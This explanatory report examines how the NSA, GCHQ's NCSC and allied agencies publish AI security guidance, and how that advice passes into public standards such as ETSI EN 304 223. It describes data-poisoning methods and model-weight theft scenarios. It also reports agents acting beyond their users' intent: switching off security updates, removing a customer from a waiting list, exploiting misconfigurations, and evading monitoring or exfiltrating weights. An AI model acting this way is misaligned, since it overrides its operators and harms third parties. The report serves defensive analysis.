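# Intelligence-agency security guidance for AI systems and the limits of public consensus standards

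## The agencies, their guidance and public standards

Intelligence agencies in several countries publish advice on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from theft and tampering. They include the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, which publishes through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). These agencies know a lot about how states break into computers, and they keep much of it secret. Open committees of companies, governments and outside experts write public technical standards, and anyone should be able to read these standards and check whether a product meets them. An agency that wants its secret knowledge to influence a standard, or even a single company's actions, has to decide how much to reveal.

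Suppose the NSA has broken into a foreign intelligence service's network and found a method for stealing AI models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. The method works through a small maintenance chip that one manufacturer puts in its servers, and an American AI company owns thousands of those servers. If the NSA tells the company to disconnect the chip, the company can be safe within days. But its engineers and its supplier will then know that somebody has discovered the method, and if the foreign service has an informant among them, it will know too. The service will look for the leak, and the NSA may lose the access that would have let it discover the next method.

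The NSA could instead publish a general recommendation to isolate maintenance networks. The company would probably treat this as one of many routine recommendations, since nothing in the wording marks it as urgent. Or the NSA could say nothing. It has a second motive for doing so, because the same chip may be used in data centres abroad that the NSA would like to break into.

### Agencies that spy and defend

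That second motive exists because the NSA has two jobs. NSA (2026) describes its field as cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence means collecting information from other people's communications and computers, and cybersecurity here means protecting one's own. GCHQ has the same two jobs. In one section of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, Parliament gave it the power to intercept and interfere with signals and equipment and told it to advise on cryptography and the protection of information. The NCSC, which opened in 2016, is the part of GCHQ that gives this advice.

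Intelligence agencies can gain knowledge of attacks that a private security firm would struggle to match. An agency's own operators learn from experience which defences stop them and which only slow them down. By spying on foreign services, the agency can also learn what they plan to do and find attacks that no victim has noticed yet. A company's security team mostly learns from the attacks it detects.

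The agency has a conflict of interest because friends and adversaries use much of the same equipment and software, so a published fix protects them all. Whenever the agency finds a weakness, it can tell the manufacturer and lose a way into adversaries' systems, or keep the weakness secret and leave its own country's users exposed.

American officials have disagreed for years about how to organise the NSA's offensive and defensive work. In December 2013 a review panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency. The NSA instead tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations in a restructuring about a decade ago called NSA21, which current and former officials still regard as a failure that bred bureaucratic confusion (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). In September 2026 the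 agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, began another restructuring. People familiar with the plan told Matishak that five "mission centers" would replace the existing directorates, including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. The NSA's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, would probably go to the center for global intelligence, so hackers and defenders would again work in different units, though still under one director.

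Germany and France keep their national cybersecurity agencies outside their foreign intelligence services. This removes much of the conflict between reporting weaknesses and exploiting them, but the cybersecurity agencies then depend on what the intelligence services choose to share. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether separate or combined agencies protect companies better, because most of the evidence would be weaknesses that an agency found and never reported.

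### The AI security centres and their partners

The NSA set up its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023, inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the unit through which it works with industry. According to NSA (2024), the center was meant to detect and counter weaknesses in AI, build partnerships with companies, laboratories, universities and selected foreign governments, promote good security practice, and keep the agency ahead of adversaries' techniques. The center's first publication, in April 2024, was joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely.

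Six other bodies signed that guidance. Two are American: the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. The other four are the national cybersecurity centres of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States. All four centres are part of their countries' signals intelligence agencies, so most of the signatories belong to agencies with the dual mission. According to the NSA, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint statement in June 2026 that AI is rapidly changing cyber risk and that they must act swiftly to stay ahead.

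The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Commerce Department and has no spying mission. It publishes technical standards and guidelines on subjects ranging from weights and measures to encryption. It usually releases a draft, invites comments from anyone, and then revises the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, is a draft on measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

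That draft comes from NIST's centre for testing AI models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As a civilian body that works with both AI companies and security agencies, CAISI should be well placed to pass knowledge between those agencies and the public, but it is small and unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that its director, Chris Fall, had left in July 2026, and by November it still had no permanent head. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer published its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still contributes to guidance and publishes drafts on method,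 so outsiders have mainly lost access to the results.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and two former officials later confirmed to the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politicians or the industry could get the centre's findings altered or muted. Others expect closeness to the president to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

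Both American centres changed their names in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The NSA's unit became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By the next day NIST had changed the title of its general page on AI to *Super intelligence* (2017).

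The change affects only vocabulary. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that it covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and that the order defines SI by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. An "SI system" in federal guidance from October 2026 therefore means the same as an "AI system" in guidance from September, and need not be superintelligent in the usual sense of surpassing the best human minds. Several departments use both terms on the same page. "SI" is also a long-standing marking on classified American documents, where it stands for "special intelligence", which covers intercepted communications.

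### Five kinds of document

News reports often call any official text on AI security a "standard" or a "rule". The texts differ a great deal in force.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Intelligence or cybersecurity agencies, often several together | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | In practice, only the organisation that follows it |
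| Threat advisory | The same agencies, about a particular attacker or attack | Nobody, unless a separate order follows | The reader, by searching its own systems for the traces described |
| Consensus standard | An open committee, such as those of the European body ETSI or the international body ISO | Those who promise to meet it, or whom a law or customer requires to | Independent auditors and anyone else with the text and access to the product |
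| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | Regulators and courts |
| Binding instruction for National Security Systems | The NSA, or an interdepartmental committee | The owners of those systems | The NSA and the owner's department, often in secret |

In October 2026 the NSA, CAISI, CISA and others released ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents under test act outside their users' intentions, for example by breaking into a system they had no permission to enter. The practices are voluntary, though the NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" every organisation using AI to adopt them.

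A threat advisory is narrower and goes out of date sooner. It typically describes what a named group of attackers has been doing and lists traces that defenders can look for, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files. Readers can check their own networks for these traces, but they usually have to take it on trust that a particular government left them.

Consensus standards get their authority from open drafts and agreement among committee members who often compete with one another. They start as voluntary but can become mandatory in practice, either because a large customer refuses to buy without a certificate or because legislators set a broad duty and leave the detail to a standard. The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach. It requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity from high-risk systems, and companies can show compliance by following recognised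 standards. The agencies know how much influence this gives to those who help write the standards. According to NSA, it and CISA published a report in July 2024 urging the United States to take part in standards bodies and lead the development of global standards.

NIST's own publications do not fit the table well. NIST invites public comment but decides the final text itself, whereas a committee would need its members' agreement. Some of its standards are mandatory for civilian federal departments but voluntary for everyone else.

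The last row of the table is the only one in which an intelligence agency can give orders. Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines a National Security System as an information system used or operated by a federal agency, or on its behalf, for intelligence, cryptology related to national security, command of military forces, weapons, or anything else critical to military or intelligence missions, except routine business such as payroll. Systems that hold classified information also count. NIST's security standards do not govern these systems. The interdepartmental Committee on National Security Systems sets policy for them, and since January 2022 the NSA's director has had presidential authority to issue binding directives to their owners. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President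 Trump gave the committee thirty days to prioritise the cyber defence of these systems in preparation for advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described similar instructions for the military's other systems and for civilian government systems.

The boundary matters for AI because most of the models worth stealing lie outside it. A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, does not run a National Security System merely because a foreign state wants the weights. If the company operates a copy of the model for the military on a classified network, that installation falls under the NSA's instructions, but the training cluster, from which somebody could copy the same weights, may not. In the invented case of the maintenance chip, the NSA could order a military data centre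 to disconnect the chip but could only advise the company that built the model.

### What classification prevents

Classified information is restricted by law to people with government permission to see it. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 defined three American levels by the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause. Information is confidential if the expected harm is "damage" to national security, secret if it is "serious damage" and top secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that an official has judged that the person needs that particular information to perform or assist with government work. An engineer at an AI company may hold a top secret clearance for one defence contract and still have no right to hear about the maintenance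 chip.

Agencies are most protective of what they call "sources and methods", meaning the people, intercepted cables and compromised computers that information comes from, and the techniques for getting it. They therefore sometimes withhold facts that look harmless. For example, a flaw in a certain chip might not be much of a secret in itself. But if only five people in a foreign intelligence service know that their colleagues exploit it, an American warning about the flaw shows the service where to look for a leak. Classification doesn't prevent others from discovering the flaw, and an academic who finds it independently can generally publish.

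Some knowledge gets out all the same, by one of four routes:

- The agency can give an unexplained instruction ("disconnect this chip") and ask the recipient to trust it.
- It can write a sanitised version of its report, which describes the danger and leaves out how the agency learned of it.
- It can brief those of the company's staff who have clearances, who may then act on the secret but may not tell their uncleared colleagues the reason.
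- It can test the company's systems itself, using methods it does not disclose, and report where they failed.

None of these gives an open committee the stated reasons that its members normally examine and dispute. Even voluntary government tests may offer outsiders little to examine. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had completed its plan for evaluating advanced models but had released neither the plan nor the measures it would use.

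### Four questions

Agencies have used some of their secret knowledge in public requirements, and withheld some, since well before anyone worried about stolen AI models. The same four questions apply to each case.

1. What was secret? It may have been a weakness, the fact that a particular state was exploiting it, or only the way the agency found out.
2. What reached the public text? A precise requirement can carry the benefit of a secret without its explanation, while a vague one may carry almost nothing.
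3. Whom did the text bind? Good advice that the most exposed companies are free to ignore may protect fewer people than a mediocre rule.
4. Who could verify it? An auditor may be able to confirm that a company has disconnected the chip and have no means of telling whether the chip was ever dangerous, or whether the agency kept quiet about a worse one. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, who established CAISI, wants powerful AI systems tested against benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". A requirement that rests on classified evidence can meet that demand only in part: the public can read the test, but has to take the reason for it on trust.

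## The 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems and its successors

The NSA's AI security center released its first guidance, the eleven-page *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on 15 April 2024, and six partner agencies also signed it. In the announcement, Dave Luber, the NSA's cybersecurity director, called the agency "uniquely positioned to provide cybersecurity guidance, AI expertise, and advanced threat analysis". A good security firm could offer the guidance and expertise, while secret knowledge would mostly show up in the threat analysis.

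The NSA wrote the guidance for owners of National Security Systems and for defence companies that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI models built by others. It is voluntary even for these readers, and it does not apply to organisations that only use an AI service run by another firm. Companies that train models are not the main audience, and for design and development the agencies refer readers to guidelines that Britain's NCSC led in 2023. The developers whose weights foreign states would most like to steal therefore fall outside the scope, although much of the advice on weights would suit them equally well.

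### What the agencies recommend

The guidance has three parts. Many of its recommendations carry bracketed codes that refer to the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of minimum practices that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation.

The first part covers preparing the environment the model will run in. The person responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI system's. The model's developer should supply a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how. The organisation should run the model in a sandbox, such as a hardened virtual machine, behind a firewall that allows only listed traffic. Staff should log in with a second factor that a fake website can't capture. The organisation should also assume that an intruder has already got in or soon will, and be able to cut every inbound connection in a major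 incident.

The second part covers protecting the system before and during use. Organisations should check digital signatures and checksums to confirm where a model came from and that nobody has altered it. Before running an imported model in their main network, they should inspect it in a separate zone and scan it for malicious code. After any modification, they should test the model for accuracy, robustness and vulnerabilities, including by attacking it themselves. Logs should record inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and trigger automatic alerts.

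The third part covers operation. Administrators need dedicated workstations. Outside experts should audit the system and try to break into it before it goes live. Each new version of the model needs a full evaluation before it replaces the old one. Backups, especially of logs, should be impossible to change.

The recommendations on model weights are scattered through the first two parts:

- Limit access to a set of privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can reach the weights alone.
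- Encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys.
- "Aggressively isolate" the storage, for example in a protected vault or a highly restricted network zone.
- Make the model's interfaces return only the data that a task needs, which makes it harder to reconstruct training data from the model's answers.
- "As feasible", disable hardware communication features that nobody needs, and protect against emanation and side-channel techniques. These are ways of reading a machine's secrets from its radio emissions, power use or timing.

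Some of this guidance is weaker than it looks. Two-person control appears only as an example of how to close "blind spots" found through the threat model, so a company could comply without adopting it. An auditor can check whether the keys are stored in a hardware security module, but has no standard for judging whether a company isolated its storage aggressively enough.

### Tracing the advice to public sources

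The NSA lists nineteen public works at the end of the guidance. Nine come from the agencies that signed it, but only one of those is the NSA's own, a 2021 paper on zero trust. Two come from other parts of the US government. The other eight come from outside government and include Google's security framework, a GitHub page, a consultancy's blog post and an academic paper on whether testing AI by attacking it is "security theater". The list doesn't rule out classified sources, since an unclassified document could hardly cite them, but readers can use it to check whether particular recommendations were already public.

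The citations show where three of the recommendations that bear most on theft and tampering come from. The advice to keep model weights in a highly restricted zone comes from a 2021 Canadian publication on dividing networks into zones. The advice on verifying a model's files cites the GitHub page for safetensors, a file format that stores weights without executable code. Developers created it because some older formats could carry hidden code that ran when somebody loaded the model. The advice to watch for repetitive queries cites a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office. A related warning, that attackers can learn how a model works by sending it many questions, cites a 2023 blog post from the consultancy Wavestone.

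Two-person control is harder to trace, because the code beside it refers to a different measure, CISA's goal of keeping administrators' accounts separate from ordinary ones. But the idea was public long before. NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes it as "dual authorization", and in July 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party control for the systems used to develop and host frontier models.

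The guidance cites no source for its advice on emanations, but the risk is publicly known. The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed in 1985 that cheap equipment could reconstruct a screen's image from its radio emissions, and NIST's catalogue includes a control for this. Of the five pieces of advice, the one on emanations sounds the most like intelligence-agency knowledge, and the US government still classifies much of the technical detail, such as how strong a signal a machine may emit. The guidance gives no emission limits, distances or shielding levels, so a company following the advice would need an expert to tell it what to do.

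A competent public source had therefore already made each of the five recommendations. The guidance says that actors who have historically stolen sensitive information and intellectual property may try to co-opt AI systems, but it does not name any state or hacking group or describe what any particular attacker has done.

### What agency authorship may still add

An agency could still have used secret knowledge to choose what to include. There are hundreds of public security measures, and the NSA's hackers know which ones have stopped them. If they had found that two-person control often stopped them and that some fashionable product never did, the agency could recommend two-person control and leave out the product without revealing anything.

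An agency's intelligence could also influence what the guidance emphasizes. The guidance closes with eight "particularly important" measures. The first, which appears nowhere in the three main parts, is to keep checking for signs of compromise on every device that people use for privileged access or critical services. Somebody at one of the agencies may have asked for it to go first because they knew that foreign services were targeting administrators' laptops. Or an editor may have added a sensible precaution late in drafting, and the order of the list means nothing. Readers can't tell which from the text.

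Comparing the guidance with public sources can show that a recommendation was not new, but not why the agencies chose it. To work out the reason, an outsider would need other evidence, such as the drafts and the comments on them, or a later disclosure of an attack that the advice had anticipated.

The NSA's name gives the guidance authority. A security manager who wants money for hardware security modules can cite the NSA to a board that would ignore a GitHub page. Agency advice can also become a contract requirement. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the US Department of Defense plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress told it to draw them from existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible. The firm expects the agencies' later guidance on AI agents to be a candidate.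 If it is used, suppliers could be bound by recommendations that nobody had to justify when they were voluntary.

### A bribed administrator and a tampered server

Suppose a defence company runs a valuable model on its own servers and follows all of the 2024 guidance, including the examples. It encrypts the weights and keeps them in an isolated zone, requires two people to approve any access to them, and sends the logs to a backup that nobody can alter.

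Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes one of the administrators. He can't copy the model weights from the vault on his own, because a colleague has to approve it. But the servers must decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and the guidance asks for encryption only in storage and in transit, not in use. An administrator who maintains those servers may be able to copy the weights from memory during a routine repair. He could also disguise the theft as a maintenance request and send it to his colleague, who approves twenty of them a day. The agencies recommend software that monitors for unusual behaviour by insiders, and it might catch him. Whether it does depends on how patient he is and how well he knows the alerts, which he may have helped to configure.

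The guidance contains nothing on vetting staff before they get this access, watching for sudden wealth or blackmail, or separating the people who run the servers from those who run the monitoring.

Suppose instead the service tampers with a server before delivery, adding a chip that can read memory and send data out. The company verifies the model's signature, which is correct because nobody has touched the model. It installs the manufacturer's security updates, which don't remove a chip the manufacturer doesn't know about. The supply chain checks in the guidance cover external models and data, but nothing in it calls for establishing where hardware came from or who handled it. The firewall would probably stop the stolen data if it left by the ordinary network. The most useful recommendation is to disable unneeded hardware communication, which would also cover the maintenance chip in the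 earlier example. But the company can't disable a channel unless it knows the channel exists, and an intelligence agency might know this when the company would not.

The gap isn't quite a failure of the guidance, since NSA tells readers to adapt it to their own threats and does not promise that it will stop a state attacker. Its intended readers also have other protections, such as the existing requirement that defence contractors use cleared staff for classified work. The gap matters more for a commercial AI company that treats the guidance as a complete list of security measures. A separate draft standard, Security Level 5, deals with state attackers.

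### Data, industrial control and supply chains

The NSA planned from the start to follow the 2024 guidance with a series. It listed data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing, incident response and recovery as likely topics.

NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. It is twice as long as its predecessor and much more concrete. It gives ten general practices, such as recording where data came from and signing every revision, then covers three risks: the data supply chain, "poisoned" data that somebody has deliberately altered, and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on.

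The most detailed passages are about data from the web. A large image dataset is often only a list of web addresses, and some of the domains on it lapse. An attacker can buy those domains and replace the pictures before the next developer downloads them. The agencies estimate that an effective attack often costs about $1,000 and sometimes as little as $60. They also describe an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before a snapshot can get false text into the published copy, even if a volunteer soon corrects the page. This method could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

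As a defence, whoever compiles a list of images should attach a cryptographic hash to each, a short code that changes if the file does, so that developers can discard altered files. Wikipedia could also take its snapshots in random order or hold back edits until somebody has reviewed them.

All of these figures come from one public paper, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues released in 2023. The agencies usefully selected it for people who don't read machine-learning research, but they didn't need secret intelligence to do so.

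The agencies suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant effects. That may well hold for criminals, but a foreign intelligence service with years available has good reason to work slowly, and a company that relied on the rule might dismiss such an attack as drift. The guidance includes no evidence on how states behave in this respect, and a threat analyst's knowledge would have helped.

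According to a notice at the end, the authors used generative AI in preparing the document. Its recommendation on building a data management framework into AI systems cites a NIST publication on digital signature schemes. The mistaken citation does little harm by itself, but a reader who accepts the advice because the NSA signed it is unlikely to look up the reference.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) followed on 3 December 2025, with the NSA's center as a co-author. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The guidance has four principles: owners should understand the risks of AI in such equipment; check that they have a business case for using it and protect the data involved; set up governance and testing; and build in safety and security practices.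 The risks CISA describes include models that drift over time and safety processes that get bypassed, both of which can happen without an attacker. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) passed the four principles on to hospitals that might use AI to run heating, energy or life-safety systems.

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) first issued the guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. In March 2026, agencies from seven other countries joined it in issuing a revised version. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the partners, with the National Intelligence Service signing for South Korea.

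TechInformed reports that the revised version divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The agencies advise buyers to quarantine and test outside data, keep a registry of verified models, and ask suppliers for an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. Contracts should limit the supplier's use of customer data for training and give the customer a right to audit. The agencies consider most hardware risks the same as those in any computer system, though AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, add drivers and firmware that an attacker could exploit. This comes somewhat closer to addressing the tampered server than the 2024 guidance did.

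Because the Australian text came first, outsiders can compare the document before and after the NSA and other agencies worked on it, which they usually can't do. ASD's ACSC published a summary of the changes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) singled out the additions on quarantining AI data and testing it before full adoption. Any careful software team would treat outside material this way. The agencies also did not rank the measures. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* says organisations should decide for themselves which ones to prioritise, although the order of priority is one of the few things an agency could improve with secret knowledge and still publish.

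### Guidance on AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and take actions with little human supervision. The first Five Eyes guidance on them, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), appeared on 30 April 2026 with the NSA and CISA as co-authors. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, because whoever subverts the agent gets that access too.
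- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as a system that checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, whether by themselves or because an attacker has manipulated them. An agent told to maximise a system's running time might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connecting agents, tools and data sources, so that a fault in one spreads to the others.
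- Accountability risks arise when a long chain of automated decisions makes it hard to find out which of them caused an error.

An invented scenario illustrates each category. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies recommend three defenses against such attacks that a company's auditor could verify: checking an agent's authority again at each request, keeping agents from writing to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

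The agencies admit they have little to report about real attacks. "Threat intelligence for agentic AI systems is still evolving", they write, and they warn that public catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents. They ask companies, researchers and governments to compile the information together. This may reflect how little anyone knew in April 2026, or the agencies may have known of cases they couldn't mention. In August, ASD's ACSC (2026) illustrated the behaviour risks with a case reported by Australia's ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

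The agencies' most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. But they also say there that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence. Later, they recommend that several agents and a human all approve high-stakes actions, so they evidently expected some readers to go beyond low-risk tasks. They leave each organisation to classify its own tasks by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and an organisation eager to use agents can classify them leniently. Crowell & Moring cite the research firm Gartner, which forecasts that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years and found that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for them.

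### Incidents that nobody ordered

CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the NSA's center and CISA wrote the October 2026 guidance on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The 2024 guidance had left such companies to other documents.

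The ten practices follow the course of an incident. Developers should prepare technical controls and staff, monitor agents and protect the monitoring itself, collect evidence, shut down unwanted activity, and strengthen containment before they resume. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The technical advice is the most direct in the series. Developers should run agents on single-use infrastructure, restrict them to an approved list of network addresses where possible, and look for channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They should design their security "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This advice treats the developer's own model as a possible intruder, whereas in 2024 the agencies asked organisations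 to keep intruders out. The dangers listed in NSA (2026) include an agent moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system.

The definition of a "control incident" excludes espionage, because it requires that neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" told the agent to act. If a foreign service hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, or if somebody has deliberately built a backdoor into the model, the agencies treat the actions as instructed. Other guidance covers such attacks, and separating them from accidents makes sense because the causes and remedies differ. But this leaves the series most specific about a danger on which intelligence agencies have no obvious exclusive knowledge. AI companies see their own agents misbehave before anyone else does. Outside researchers had also taken up the subject more than a year earlier, including Somani, Friedman and colleagues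 (2025) in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

### Whether the advice has become more specific

Between 2024 and 2026 the agencies moved from general computer security, with some additions for AI, to measures specific to AI. An engineer could turn much of the guidance on data and agents directly into tests. But the guidance contains hardly any more information than before about what particular attackers do. Its scenarios are invented, its figures come from published research, and its taxonomies come from NIST and non-profit groups.

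The agencies do sometimes publish specific technical details. In October 2026, the NSA joined the FBI in an advisory on Chinese government-linked hackers (NSA, 2026). The keywords on its announcement include the group name Flax Typhoon and files such as "Curlc4.txt" and "DC.exe", which network defenders can search for immediately. Secrecy doesn't always prevent the agencies from publishing such details. One likely difference is that hackers leave traces on victims' machines, which the agencies can describe without exposing a source. Attacks on AI systems may have left fewer traces, or the agencies may know of them only through sources they need to protect. Guidance also has to stay useful for years, while a file name may be useless within a month.

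### The case for generic advice

If attackers routinely get in through weak controls, broad advice on those controls will protect more organisations than a detailed account of one state's best technique. CISA and NIST chose their performance goals to counter "the most common and impactful threats", and the 2024 guidance directs readers to an earlier joint advisory titled *Weak Security Controls and Practices Routinely Exploited for Initial Access*. A hospital whose administrators share a password, for example, will gain far more from fixing that than from shielding its servers against radio eavesdropping, and most organisations resemble the hospital more than a frontier AI company.

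Basic measures also help against states. A foreign service that can use a stolen password doesn't need to bribe anyone, and blocking the easy methods forces it to use more expensive ones that are more likely to be discovered. Generic advice can work against attacks that the agencies haven't discovered, without revealing anything about the attacks they know of.

None of this requires an intelligence agency, though, since CISA and NIST, which don't collect intelligence, already publish the basics. The NSA's involvement is easiest to justify if its name leads organisations to follow advice they would otherwise ignore. That is plausible for defence contractors, which depend for their business on the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department. But the NSA recommended the 2024 guidance especially for "high-threat, high-value environments", where organisations are most likely to have the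 basics in place already and to face an attacker who bribes an administrator.

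## How British agency guidance became a European AI security standard

Companies can ignore agency guidance, but a government can submit it to a standards committee. If the committee adopts it, customers can demand it and auditors can check for it. Britain did this with its advice on securing AI. The NCSC led the writing of guidelines in November 2023, the British government based a code of practice on them in January 2025, and the code became a European standard that December. All the texts are public, so anyone can trace a requirement from the intelligence agency to the committee and see who changed it.

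### Four texts in two years

The partners on NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* included the NSA, the FBI and the German and French cybersecurity agencies. The law firm Reed Smith counted 21 agencies and ministries besides NCSC and CISA. The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* followed on 31 January 2025. The government planned from the start to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard, so it used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards do. The code arranges its advice under 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the disposal of old models and data. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and between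 83% and 90% supported each principle.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* came out in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 items under them. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European standard also needs the votes of national standards bodies. These bodies received a draft in September 2025, and Slovenia's took public comments on it until 30 November. ETSI adopted the result on 8 December as EN 304 223. The latest version, V2.1.1, dates from that month. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

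ETSI's EN 304 223 is a voluntary standard. Estonia's standards catalogue lists it as valid from 31 December 2025 and does not link it to any European directive or regulation. A company that meets the standard is therefore not presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, although a customer can still require the standard in a contract.

### What changed in the wording

The table follows four requirements. The attacks it mentions include model inversion, which recovers training data from a model's answers, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in that data.

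| Subject | Guidelines, November 2023 | UK code, January 2025 | European standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Assess what would happen if an attacker compromised an AI component, document the decisions, and consider that threats may grow as AI systems become more valuable targets | Developers and operators "shall analyse threats"; threat modelling "should" cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference | Same words as the code |
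| Choosing defences | Choose protections for confidentiality according to the use and the threat model | Operators "shall apply controls" after weighing factors that include cost, in line with "their corporate risk tolerance" | Same words as the code |
| Protecting the model | Guard against attackers who acquire the weights or reconstruct the model by querying it | Where weights "could be confidential", developers "shall put proportionate protections in place"; they shall also limit attacks through the query interface | Same words as the code |
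| Proving that a model is genuine | Share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends | Developers "shall release" hashes for model components that they make available to others | Same words as the code |

The largest changes came between the guidelines and the code, when the government turned advice into requirements, named particular attacks, and added some precise duties. For instance, developers who train on public data must document where they got it, and should record the web address and time of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker poisoned a website, the developer can check whether the training data included the poisoned version.

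But the code leaves out the guidelines' explanation of how an attacker might obtain a model, and their warning that threats would grow as AI systems gained value. That warning was mild, and any outside expert could have written it, but it was the closest these passages came to a threat analyst's judgement. The requirement on weights also became vaguer. Neither the code nor the standard defines "proportionate", and neither mentions encrypting the weights or requiring two people to approve access, both of which the 2024 joint guidance mentions.

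The wording hardly changed between the British code and the European standard. ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", but the standard's list of references omits the British code, so readers cannot tell which code is meant. The committee did extend the definition of system operators to include those who only maintain a system, and it explained how the standard's roles relate to those in the AI Act. It also added two cross-references that seem to be mistakes. One cites a clause on supply chains as if it covered securing data, and the other cites a clause on infrastructure as if it covered open-source material.

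The committee made one change that reduced the agencies' influence, at least on paper. In April 2025 ETSI listed the NCSC's 2023 guidelines among the documents "necessary for the application" of the specification. In December it moved them to a list of documents "not required for conformance", so a company can now claim to meet the standard without having read them. The April listing can't have meant much in practice, though, because the same list included an Amazon white paper and a test version of OpenAI's safety framework.

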